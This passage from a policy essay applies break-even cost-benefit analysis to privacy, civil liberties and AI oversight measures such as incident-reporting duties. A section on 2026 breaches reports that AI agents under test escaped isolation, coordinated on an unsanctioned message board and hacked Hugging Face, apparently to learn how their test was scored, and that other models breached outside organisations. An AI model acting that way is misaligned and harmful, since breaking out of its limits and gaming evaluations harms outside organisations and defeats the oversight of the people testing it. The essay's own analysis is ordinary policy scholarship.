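Someone who thinks that merely storing a record harms its subject will use the first row. Someone who thinks the harm falls on journalists, their sources and political activists might use the third, and ask whether the programme costs each of them $105 a year. If several groups are harmed, the sum of their losses has to be compared with the $33.3 million.

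The cost of 10 cents per resident is small, but the programme would also give each resident only 10 cents' worth of protection a year. Whether the programme is worthwhile depends on how the two figures compare, not on how small either one is.

TSA could have done this calculation for its scanners. If they prevented the loss of one Boeing 737-700 every four years, the benefit would be about $268 million a year, $64 million more than TSA's cost estimate. If the scanners checked 500 million passengers a year, the programme would break even if each passenger's loss of privacy were valued at about 13 cents. Commenters could then have discussed whether a scan that shows only a generic outline causes a greater loss than that 13 cents.

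US agencies have more experience using break-even analysis to count values such as dignity as benefits than as costs. In *Virtue Analysis*, Marisam (2014) quotes legal scholar Rachel Bayefsky's observation that every existing agency analysis that discussed dignity treated it as a benefit, never as a cost. Marisam warns that conservatives may see the method as biased towards regulation if agencies count such values only as benefits.

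He also considers rules with unpriced values on both sides. At the terminal, the guards might reassure some passengers and humiliate others. He discusses presuming that the two effects cancel out, which would make it harder for officials to manipulate the result. But this again leaves both values out of the analysis. A better approach is to solve for the difference between them. The terminal scheme breaks even when the average passenger's loss from the searches exceeds the value of the reassurance by 30 cents.

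Officials can still choose which values to mention. Marisam imagines one administration citing "magnanimity" to support a rule and another citing "temperance" to block one. He suggests that the White House office that reviews regulations could publish a list of permitted values or develop one case by case. For security measures, an analyst can reduce the problem by naming the affected liberties before calculating the threshold.

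### Treating rights as limits

Putting a price on a liberty and solving for its break-even price both assume that a large enough benefit could justify taking it away. Many people reject this for at least some rights. They think, for example, that a government may not knowingly imprison an innocent person to deter terrorists, however many attacks this would prevent. On this view, these rights rule out some options, and cost-benefit analysis can only help the government choose among the rest.

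Similar objections have a long history in debates about regulation. The political scientist Steven Kelman argued that some acts are right even when their costs exceed their benefits, and he opposed putting dollar values on things people don't buy and sell. The Center for Progressive Reform published a post calling the Obama administration's decision to apply cost-benefit analysis to the prison rape rule "bizarre and unfortunate".

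LPE Project's *The Limits of the Cost-Benefit Worldview* describes how people who use cost-benefit analysis to defend a right concede that costs could outweigh it. For example, a disabled person who argues that a ramp is cheap compared with its benefits accepts that a high enough cost would be a valid reason to refuse it. Similarly, someone who opposes the phone records programme because privacy is worth more than 10 cents would have to support the programme if it prevented enough attacks.

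Bayefsky, in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, takes a position between these critics and the economists. She thinks agencies should weigh dignity against monetary costs without putting a price on it. One practical reason is that the Justice Department's 5-cent threshold for accessible toilets combined dignity with safety and independence, so it doesn't measure the value of dignity alone. Her deeper objection is that pricing dignity at any amount treats it as the wrong kind of thing.

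Bayefsky argues that a government's decision to give up $10 million to protect dignity is different from pricing dignity at $10 million or more. When someone buys a product, the price is its full equivalent. But when a government decides that protecting people's dignity would cost too much, those people still lose something that has no exact equivalent. This difference doesn't change the arithmetic of a single break-even decision, but it matters when an analyst wants to reuse the number, because Bayefsky especially opposes carrying a value for dignity from one context to another. That is good advice for privacy too, since an analyst can learn little about the value of phone records from a price for bag searches.

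The law professor Arden Rowell worries that refusing to price something treats it as if people would pay nothing for it. She argues that what people would pay is at least a partial measure of its value. Bayefsky answers that declining to price dignity is different from pricing it at zero. Bayefsky is right in principle, but TSA's analysis shows how easily an unpriced cost can have no effect on the result. An agency that follows Bayefsky's advice has to solve for the threshold and discuss it.

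Posner, in *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, suspects that agencies can put a monetary value on dignity at least sometimes. He warns that if dignity could override the cost-benefit calculation, the Environmental Protection Agency could justify almost any rule by arguing that pollution puts people in hospital, where they undergo undignified procedures.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser give the economists' main reply to the claim that rights are absolute. Some people insist that civil liberties must never give way, and others that the government must remove every risk of being killed. The government can't meet both demands, because protecting liberties completely would leave an enormous risk of terrorism, and removing that risk would require abandoning most liberties. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that Americans don't normally let the police stop and inspect every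 car, but would accept it if a serial killer were on the loose.

This is convincing about liberties as a whole, but it doesn't show that people would trade away every right. Someone can accept roadblocks and airport queues while holding that the government must never torture anyone. The survey is consistent with some rights being open to trade-offs and others being absolute. About 29 percent of the students who would not be selected stopped opposing profiling as the wait rose from 10 minutes to an hour, so they would accept it if it saved enough time. Another 26 percent still opposed it at an hour. They may have considered profiling wrong however much time it saved, or only wanted a larger saving than the survey offered.

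Studies that put a price on civil liberties may exclude people who refuse to trade them. Potoglou and colleagues excluded 31 of 2,058 respondents who gave the same answer in all eight sets of journeys, a group that would include anyone who refused every journey on principle. They had good statistical reasons, and so few people would hardly change the average, but the resulting price reflects only people who are willing to make trade-offs.

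In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, DeLong replied to Kelman that using the method doesn't commit anyone to a crude utilitarianism, and defended it as a practical way to advance whatever values people hold. This defense leaves room for limits on the method. Posner and Sunstein accept that the law already excludes some moral commitments from the calculation. They also accept that the main reason for protecting moral values is not to prevent losses to the people who hold such commitments.

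An analyst can include a limit by removing the options that violate it before comparing the rest. Suppose that for the same $5 million, the terminal's guards could remove 60 percent of the risk by searching people according to their ethnicity, or 40 percent by searching at random. If the law forbids ethnic profiling, only the random searches remain. The analyst can still report that the limit raises the expected loss by $4 million a year, or 40 cents per passenger. Those who support the limit can openly accept that cost and keep supporting it, even if the average passenger would prefer to have the 40 cents.

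## Adapting the calculation to AI oversight

No published study appears to apply Mueller and Stewart's method to AI oversight. The closest work is on how much a country should spend to avoid being destroyed by AI. In that work, the amount of risk the spending would remove is usually an assumption, whereas a break-even analysis would solve for it.

The same formula applies to AI, but there is much less evidence for checking the result. Analysts of terrorism have decades of recorded attacks to draw on, while the record of AI incidents is short and most of them were contained. The lack of evidence matters most when the feared loss is extreme, because almost any cheap measure then breaks even, whether or not it does much good. An analyst can make the test more demanding by including the chance that officials misuse the new power, but that chance is also very hard to estimate.

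### What carries over

The arithmetic is the same as before. If a duty on AI companies to report to the government costs $50 million a year, and the expected annual loss is $1 billion, the duty has to remove 5 percent of the risk to break even.

For AI, the baseline includes the safety work that companies would do anyway. They already test their models and restrict some uses, partly because customers want products that follow instructions.

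The costs of an AI rule include any benefits it delays or prevents. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, quotes John McGinnis's claim that there is "an overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks, because it would impede progress that has extraordinary benefits. Suppose AI adds $500 billion a year to national output. A rule that reduces that gain by 0.1% costs $500 million a year, ten times the direct cost of the reporting duty. McGinnis's argument is therefore much stronger against rules that delay new models than against rules that only require companies to report information.

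### The 2026 breaches

In 2026, AI agents broke into several outside organisations. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for example by writing and running software.) In the largest case, from 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

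At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests since April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that malicious code published by one model ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

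That makes five disclosed incidents in the first nine months of the year, or between six and seven a year. If such incidents happen independently and at random, five in nine months is consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 16 a year. If the average incident costs $20 million, the expected annual loss is about $133 million, and a measure that costs $10 million a year must reduce that loss by 7.5 percent to break even. Across the range of rates, the required reduction is between about 3 and 23 percent. This range is wide, but people can still debate it sensibly, and more data will narrow it.

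Analysts can also use losses from ordinary hacking. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, cites studies of the cost of data breaches and global cybercrime.

The count may miss breaches that companies didn't notice or disclose, and the Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700. The baseline is also changing. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Better precautions could make breaches rarer, but more capable agents could make them more common or more damaging.

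The breaches are much less useful for estimating the probability of a disaster that would cost trillions of dollars. No AI accident has caused one, but such an accident has been plausible for only a few years. If the true probability were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of four years without such a disaster would be 99.6 percent. At 10 percent a year, it would still be 66 percent. Four years without a disaster are therefore not enough to determine whether the annual probability is 0.1 percent or a hundredth of that.

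For some dangers, scientists can estimate the frequency of large events from that of small ones. Parson (2007) reports in *The Big One* that asteroids about 10 metres wide strike the Earth more than once a year, those about 100 metres wide every few thousand years, and those one to two kilometres wide once every 100,000 to one million years. Astronomers can check these rates by counting the objects in space and studying old craters.

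An analyst who tried this with AI would have to extrapolate from a $20 million breach to a $10 trillion disaster, a loss 500,000 times as large. If a loss 100 times as large is 100 times as rare, the disaster would happen about once in 75,000 years, but if it is only ten times as rare, about once in 106 years. Five incidents are too few to establish which pattern is right, or whether there is any pattern. The worst disaster might also have nothing to do with hacking. The number of earlier break-ins would be a poor guide, for instance, to the likelihood of someone using AI to design a deadly virus.

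### Two assumed scenarios

The rest of the analysis uses two scenarios. Their numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, not forecasts.

- **Ordinary-loss scenario:** a $100 billion loss with a yearly probability of 1 percent. The expected annual loss is $1 billion. An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down a large part of a country's electricity supply might do this much damage, which is half of Mueller and Stewart's estimate for 11 September.
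- **Extreme-loss scenario:** a $10 trillion loss with a yearly probability of 0.1 percent. The expected annual loss is $10 billion. At $14.2 million per life, this is equivalent to about 700,000 deaths with no other damage. It is terrible but far short of human extinction.

| Yearly cost of the measure | Break-even risk reduction, ordinary loss | Break-even risk reduction, extreme loss |
|---|---|---|
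| $5 million | 0.5 percent | 0.05 percent |
| $50 million | 5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| $500 million | 50 percent | 5 percent |
| $2 billion | 200 percent | 20 percent |

A $2 billion measure can't pay for itself in the ordinary-loss scenario. In the extreme scenario, it breaks even if it removes a fifth of the risk, because the event does a hundred times more damage and is only ten times less likely.

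The probability in the extreme-loss scenario is also much easier to dispute. If it were 0.001 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the expected annual loss would be $100 million, and the $50 million measure would have to remove half of the risk to break even. We can barely use the record of AI incidents to choose between these two probabilities.

### When almost every measure passes

Suppose, in the extreme-loss scenario, that two measures each cost $50 million a year. The first removes 10 percent of the risk and prevents $1 billion of expected loss, while the second removes 0.6 percent and prevents $60 million. Both pass the test, though the first prevents almost 17 times as much loss. The second would fail if it removed only 0.4 percent of the risk, but nobody could measure the difference between 0.6 and 0.4 percent for a disaster that has never happened.

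The problem gets worse as the loss grows. If AI killed all of the roughly 340 million residents of the United States, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion at $10 million per life. If the yearly probability of that loss were 0.1 percent, a $50 million measure would break even by removing 0.0015 percent of the risk. With a threshold that low, someone could justify new reporting forms and a larger office to review them, even if they barely reduced the risk.

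Some object that risk analysis fails when a huge loss is multiplied by a tiny probability. Mueller and Stewart answered that the problem is people's ability to use the results, not the method itself. They are right about the arithmetic, but their answer doesn't help an official choose between measures that all pass the break-even test.

Their reply about nuclear terrorism is more useful here. They argue that people who fear it should pay for measures aimed at it. Likewise, someone who defends an AI rule by pointing to engineered viruses should explain how the rule would stop one.

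Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, Martin Weitzman's "Dismal Theorem" holds that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for the very worst outcomes, even when their probability is tiny. William Nordhaus objected that, by this reasoning, the world should spend $10 trillion to avoid a one-in-100-billion chance of being hit by an asteroid. That spending would break even only if the asteroid caused a loss of a trillion trillion dollars.

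Even when each measure passes the break-even test on its own, a country may be unable to afford them all. Martin and Pindyck (2014) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that judging each catastrophe in isolation can lead to bad policy. Their examples include surveillance to prevent nuclear terrorism. If ten dangers each seemed to justify spending 15 percent of national income, the total would be 150 percent. Each sacrifice also makes people poorer, so the next one hurts more.

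One alternative is to compare measures by how much risk each removes per dollar. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* describes Sunstein as favouring cost-effectiveness over cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks, so that regulators choose the least costly way to reach their goal. Regulators then don't have to put a price on a catastrophe, but they still have to estimate what each measure would achieve and decide how ambitious the goal should be.

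### Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and the father of the Posner who wrote with Sunstein, developed a method closely related to break-even analysis in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, which he called "inverse cost-benefit analysis". The method divides a government's yearly spending on a danger by the loss the danger would cause, and treats the result as the probability implied by the spending. If the true probability is much higher, the government should spend more.

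Reason magazine reports a talk in which Posner considered an engineered plague that killed 100 million Americans. He valued the deaths at $700 trillion and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, so the implied probability of an attack was 1 in 500,000 a year. Posner thought the true probability was much higher.

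This is the formula for the required attack rate, with the risk reduction set at 100 percent. If the research would remove only 5 percent of the risk, the $2 billion breaks even at a probability of 1 in 25,000. Parson criticises Posner for ignoring how well the spending works. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the risk, and if a cheap fix would remove the whole risk, there is no reason to spend more than the fix costs. Posner also compares total spending with the total risk, although the decision is usually about what the next dollar would achieve.

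The method works best for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate the probability of an impact. Posner put the loss from a two-kilometre asteroid at $3 quadrillion. Spending of $4 million a year implied a probability of 1 in 750 million, but the estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000, or 3,000 times higher. Parson is persuaded by the case for doing more, since even large corrections to these figures would not reverse it.

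A dispute about a particle collider in New York State shows how the method works without such data. Some people feared the collider might create a particle that would start a chain reaction and destroy the Earth. Posner assumed that its research was worth $250 million a year, so over its lifetime its benefits would exceed its costs by $400 million. He then subtracted $500 million for a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of destroying the planet, which left the costs $100 million above the benefits. With one team's upper limit of 1 in 500 million, the risk would cost only $10 million and the benefits would easily exceed the costs. But if the research were worth $200 million a year, the costs would exceed the benefits even with no risk.

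AI is more like the collider than the asteroid, because the probability of disaster comes from theory and argument, and strict limits on the danger may also limit the research. Parson thinks such decisions are likely to reflect whether people favour caution or the bold pursuit of knowledge, and that people may use the numbers only to justify a choice they have already made. Posner didn't apply his method to AI because he thought it would take decades of scientific advances before superintelligent machines became a real threat.

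He also, strangely, cut the value of a life from $2 million to $50,000 for deaths with a yearly probability below one in a million. An asteroid that killed all six billion people therefore counted as a $600 trillion loss, a fifth of the loss from one that killed 1.5 billion. Parson rejects this adjustment. An analysis of a range of AI disasters should use the same value of life for all of them.

### Jones on spending against extinction

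Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000. That is more than the yearly economic output (GDP) per person in the United States, which is $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

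He then models how well safety spending works. In the baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Unlimited spending could remove only half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

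These recommendations don't fit the baseline assumptions. Spending a full year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000, less than a third of the cost.

The March 2025 version of the paper seems to mix its units. It measures the value of life in years of income but spending as a share of ten years' income, so it counts ten years of spending as if it were one year's. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, warns about a similar mismatch and insists on comparing yearly costs with yearly expected losses. With consistent units, the best level of spending is zero in Jones's baseline case and about 5 percent of GDP when he also counts the welfare of one future generation. The simulations have the same problem, and correcting it would make spending nothing the best choice in well over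 a third of them.

The simple calculation still gives a useful break-even point. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, and removing the whole 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 per person, so the spending breaks even if it removes 8.5 percent of the risk. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would remove about 3.3 percent. Someone who thinks AI safety research is much more effective than that can still support the spending, and it is then clear that the disagreement is about how effective the research is.

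The abstract of Jones's published chapter keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios. In a January 2026 article by Gilson for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't give the exact right figure.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches an even larger number, finding that an ideal planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid a risk of even about 1 percent. It concludes that there is colossal underinvestment in AI safety. But it compares a world with the risk to one where spending has removed it completely, so the 10 percent is the highest justifiable cost of a measure that eliminates the risk. For a measure that removed a twentieth of the risk, the limit would be closer to 0.5 percent.

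*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm humans, without examining whether it would have reasons to harm or help them. If such an AI would do harm in only half of cases, the probability of disaster is half as high and the break-even risk reduction doubles.

These large numbers don't depend on valuing people in the distant future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, argue that many measures against catastrophes pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They warn governments against relying on the value of all future generations, because a policy based on it would require extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk, and most voters would reject it.

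### Can anyone supply the probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound basis for these probabilities. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can make predictions from past observations and physics. There are no similar past events and no reliable theory for predicting human extinction caused by AI, so a forecast is only a guess.

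The main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts spent months trying to persuade each other. The table spreads the participants' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 evenly over 78 years. For each estimate, it shows how effective a $50 million measure would have to be to break even if the loss were $10 trillion. Extinction would be far worse than a $10 trillion loss, so the last column illustrates only how much the forecasts differ.

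| Forecast from the tournament | Chance by 2100 | Chance per year | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, upper quartile | 12 percent | 0.16 percent | 0.3 percent |
| AI experts, median | 3 percent | 0.039 percent | 1.3 percent |
| AI experts, lower quartile | 0.25 percent | 0.003 percent | 16 percent |
| Forecasting experts, upper quartile | 1 percent | 0.013 percent | 3.9 percent |
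| Forecasting experts, median | 0.38 percent | 0.005 percent | 10 percent |

The forecasting experts' lower-quartile estimate was too close to zero to read from the published graph. Anyone who put the chance below about 0.04 percent would have to reject the measure even if it worked perfectly.

Track records don't show which forecasters are right about rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives an answer below 1 percent. Telling them apart with confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster can therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still have an excellent track record over a lifetime.

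They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI development, and recommend policies that do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible. In break-even terms, a measure's benefits should at least equal its costs when only ordinary losses are counted. This is a sensible way to avoid arguing about the extreme case, though one reader replied that policies should also do well if the risk is high. A cheap reporting duty, for example, might break even on ordinary losses and still be far too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

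*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends the use of probabilities. Hickman works for the forecasting website Metaculus, where the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent by 11 February 2022. Russia invaded on 24 February. During the same weeks, some articles confidently predicted no invasion.

Forecasters handled this unusual event better than many commentators did. Their success doesn't show that they can do the same for AI, because history has many invasions and no human extinctions.

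Hickman's other argument is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asks by how much. People who refuse to give a probability still have to make decisions that depend on some belief about the risk.

Break-even analysis helps a little because an official only has to judge whether the probability of a loss is above or below a threshold, which is easier than estimating it. If a $50 million measure would remove 5 percent of the risk of a $10 trillion loss, it breaks even at a probability of 0.01 percent a year. Unfortunately, the median estimate among AI experts in the tournament is above that threshold, and the median among forecasting experts is below it.

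Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that, while we can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it, it is hard to imagine AI development with no safety work, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a good product. Break-even analysis, however, only needs a baseline without the particular measure under review. Published forecasts rarely fit that baseline, because each forecaster may have assumed different laws and different precautions by companies.

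### Adding the abuse term

All these calculations of extreme risk leave out the harm the government might do with its new powers. A reviewer of Posner's book for the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, complained that Posner answered every catastrophe by giving more to the state, which the reviewer considered the greatest catastrophe of all. A 2016 Econlib post quoted the journalist Ronald Bailey asking why nobody applied the logic of unlikely catastrophes to bad government policies.

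An analyst can include this danger with an abuse term, which is the added yearly probability that someone seriously misuses the power, multiplied by the loss the misuse would cause. The measure then breaks even when:

*probability × loss × risk reduction = direct cost + (added probability of abuse × loss from abuse)*

An oversight power has to do better than break even to be worthwhile. Its costs also include smaller harms that happen even when officials follow the rules, such as a routine loss of privacy.

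In the extreme-loss scenario, a measure that removes 5 percent of the risk is worth $500 million a year, or $450 million after direct costs of $50 million. Suppose the worst misuse would cost $1 trillion, perhaps because a government used its control over AI to persecute opponents and stay in power. The measure then breaks even if it adds 0.045 percentage points to the annual probability of such misuse, or about one additional case every 2,200 years.

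Nobody can say with confidence whether a new power would add more or less than 0.045 percent to the probability of abuse. The benefit estimate is no more certain, because it depends on an assumed probability of 0.1 percent. The next table shows how much the tolerable abuse probability changes with the other inputs when the direct cost stays at $50 million and the loss from abuse at $1 trillion.

| Yearly probability of the $10 trillion disaster | Tolerable abuse probability if the measure removes 5 percent | Tolerable abuse probability if the measure removes 1 percent |
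|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.495 percent a year | 0.095 percent a year |
| 0.1 percent | 0.045 percent a year | 0.005 percent a year |
| 0.01 percent | none | fails without any abuse |

Two people can therefore agree on a measure's cost and effectiveness and still reach opposite conclusions, because one is more afraid of AI and the other of the government. Without the abuse term, the calculation would omit the second person's concern and so favor the first person's conclusion.

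The abuse term can be exaggerated just as the risk from AI can. An opponent of a rule could imagine a permanent world dictatorship, put the loss at $1 quadrillion, and reject any measure that added even a one-in-two-million chance of it. Mueller and Stewart quote Schneier's warning that worst-case thinking "can be used to support any position or its opposite". In his example, a nuclear power plant might melt down if we build it, but society might run out of power and collapse if we don't. An analyst should hold the danger of abuse to the same standard as the danger from AI, by asking what steps would lead from the rule to the disaster and what evidence there is for each step.

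The word "added" also matters because a new AI rule may make little difference to what a government could do if it can already seize a company's records and spy on its critics. But a rule that gathers sensitive information in one place could help a future government that the rule's drafters never imagined.

The size of the term also depends on the kind of rule. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that rules restricting how companies release models need careful cost-benefit analysis, but that requiring developers to register their largest systems has practically negligible downsides. That is plausible if the register only lists names and models, but less plausible if the government also demands customer records or can shut a system down.

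Putting abuse into the formula also lets an analyst work out what a safeguard is worth. Suppose the measure in the example raises the annual probability of a $1 trillion abuse by 0.06 percentage points. The abuse term is $600 million, and the measure fails by $150 million. Suppose also that independent audits and a requirement to get a judge's approval cost $10 million a year and halve the probability of abuse. These safeguards also slow officials down, so the measure removes only 4 percent of the risk from AI instead of 5 percent. The benefit falls to $400 million, but the costs fall to $360 million, and the measure passes by $40 million.

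## Testing a reporting duty for AI developers

A report from an AI company prevents harm only if someone learns something new from it and acts usefully on it. At an assumed cost of $50 million a year, a reporting duty has to remove 5 percent of the risk to break even in the ordinary-loss scenario and 0.5 percent in the extreme-loss scenario. In the illustrative calculation below, the duty removes slightly under 5 percent, so it narrowly fails to break even in the ordinary-loss scenario, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse that result.

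### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, every three months, send the office a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

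New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, starting in 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

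Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a national reporting rule in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have covered developers and the owners of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

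### How a report reduces risk

A report prevents a disaster only if the company files it, it contains something the recipient didn't know, the recipient acts in time, and the action works. The risk reduction is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose companies file 80 percent of the reports that could warn of a disaster, and 30 percent of those contain new information. Officials act on 40 percent of the new information in time, and their action works half the time. The duty then reduces the risk by 4.8 percent (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.048).

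In the ordinary-loss scenario, the duty prevents $48 million of expected loss a year, $2 million less than it costs. It would break even if companies filed 84 percent of the reports instead of 80. Nobody can estimate these probabilities that precisely, so we can't tell from this calculation whether the duty is worth its cost in this scenario. In the extreme-loss scenario, the same duty prevents $480 million a year, far more than it costs, provided we accept the assumed 0.1 percent probability of disaster.

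The 80 percent estimate for filing may be too high, because companies may not notice some incidents and the law doesn't require them to report others. California's SB 53 defines critical safety incidents to include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

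Suppose companies notice 70 percent of the warning signs, the law covers 60 percent of those, and companies comply 95 percent of the time. They would then file only about 40 percent of the useful reports, and the risk reduction would fall from 4.8 to 2.4 percent.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cost more, but it would address a perverse incentive, since a company that must report whatever it finds but doesn't have to look has a reason to look less.

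Information that companies would have disclosed anyway does not count as a benefit of a reporting law, although getting it to officials sooner or in more detail can. OpenAI, for example, publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack even though the state said SB 53 did not require a report.

Officials also need time to read the reports. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists how to sort incident information among the decisions California still has to make. Suppose the state receives 500 reports a year and can investigate 50. If it chose which to investigate at random, it would act in time on 4 percent of the useful ones instead of 40 percent, and the duty would remove only 0.48 percent of the risk. The duty would then not break even in either scenario. Sensible sorting would do better than random choice, but a broader duty can be less effective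 if the office that receives the reports doesn't grow with it.

A reporting duty can also reduce risk before anyone files a report, because companies may take more care to avoid incidents they would have to disclose. If this removed 2 percent of the risk, and reports removed 4.8 percent of what remained, the total reduction would be 6.7 percent. The duty would be worth $67 million a year in the ordinary-loss scenario and would pass the break-even test.

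Audits like those in Illinois could make companies more likely to file. If they raised the filing rate from 80 to 95 percent, the reports would remove 5.7 percent of the risk instead of 4.8 percent. In the ordinary-loss scenario, that improvement is worth $9 million a year, so adding audits to an existing duty would be worthwhile if they cost less than that. But the duty and the audits together break even only if the audits cost no more than $7 million a year, because the duty alone costs $2 million more than its benefits are worth.

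Without audits, a company may be tempted to hide an incident. If it thought the authorities had a 50 percent chance of discovering an unreported incident, a $1 million penalty would have an expected cost of $500,000. The damage to its reputation from reporting the incident could easily cost more. But SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, which should make hiding an incident riskier.

### What the US cyber-incident rule costs

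The nearest official model is a proposed rule on hacking from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) would require organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. They would have 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

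The rule is not yet final. Congress passed the underlying law in 2022 and wanted a final rule within 18 months of the proposal, which came out in April 2024. CISA sent its final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

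CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years. It expected the rule to cover 316,244 organisations, which would file 210,525 reports. The average cost is therefore about $12,400 a report, very little of which is for filling in forms.

| Item | Cost over 11 years |
|---|---|
| Government staff and systems | $1,175 million |
| Covered organisations learning the rule (13 hours each) | $502 million |
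| Other organisations checking that the rule doesn't apply to them | $432 million |
| Storing data about incidents | $306 million |
| Covered organisations reviewing the requirements each year | $122 million |
| Completing reports | $79 million |
| Help-desk calls and enforcement | $4 million |

Completing a report costs only about $375 on average. The $432 million comes from almost 13 million organisations that would each spend about 15 minutes finding out they are exempt.

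These figures don't apply directly to AI developers. Few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, so an AI law avoids most of the cost of having millions of organisations read it. But the government still needs an office that can understand the reports, and CISA notes that much of its own spending wouldn't depend on how many organisations the rule covered. The cost per report could be far higher for AI. If the duty cost $50 million a year and developers filed 100 reports a year, each report would cost $500,000.

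CISA's estimate also assumes that an organisation already knows about the incident. A cost estimate for a law that requires developers to monitor their models must include the cost of finding incidents as well. The $50 million is therefore still an assumption. It could be made up of, for example, $10 million for a public office and $4 million for each of ten developers.

### The benefits CISA didn't calculate

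CISA describes the benefits of its rule without putting a value on them. It says reports would help it warn other organisations, help software companies fix flaws, and help police catch criminals. It cites a study in which organisations were almost five times as likely to fix a flaw quickly if CISA had issued an alert about it. The study is encouraging evidence that recipients act on warnings, but it doesn't show how many warnings would depend on the new reports.

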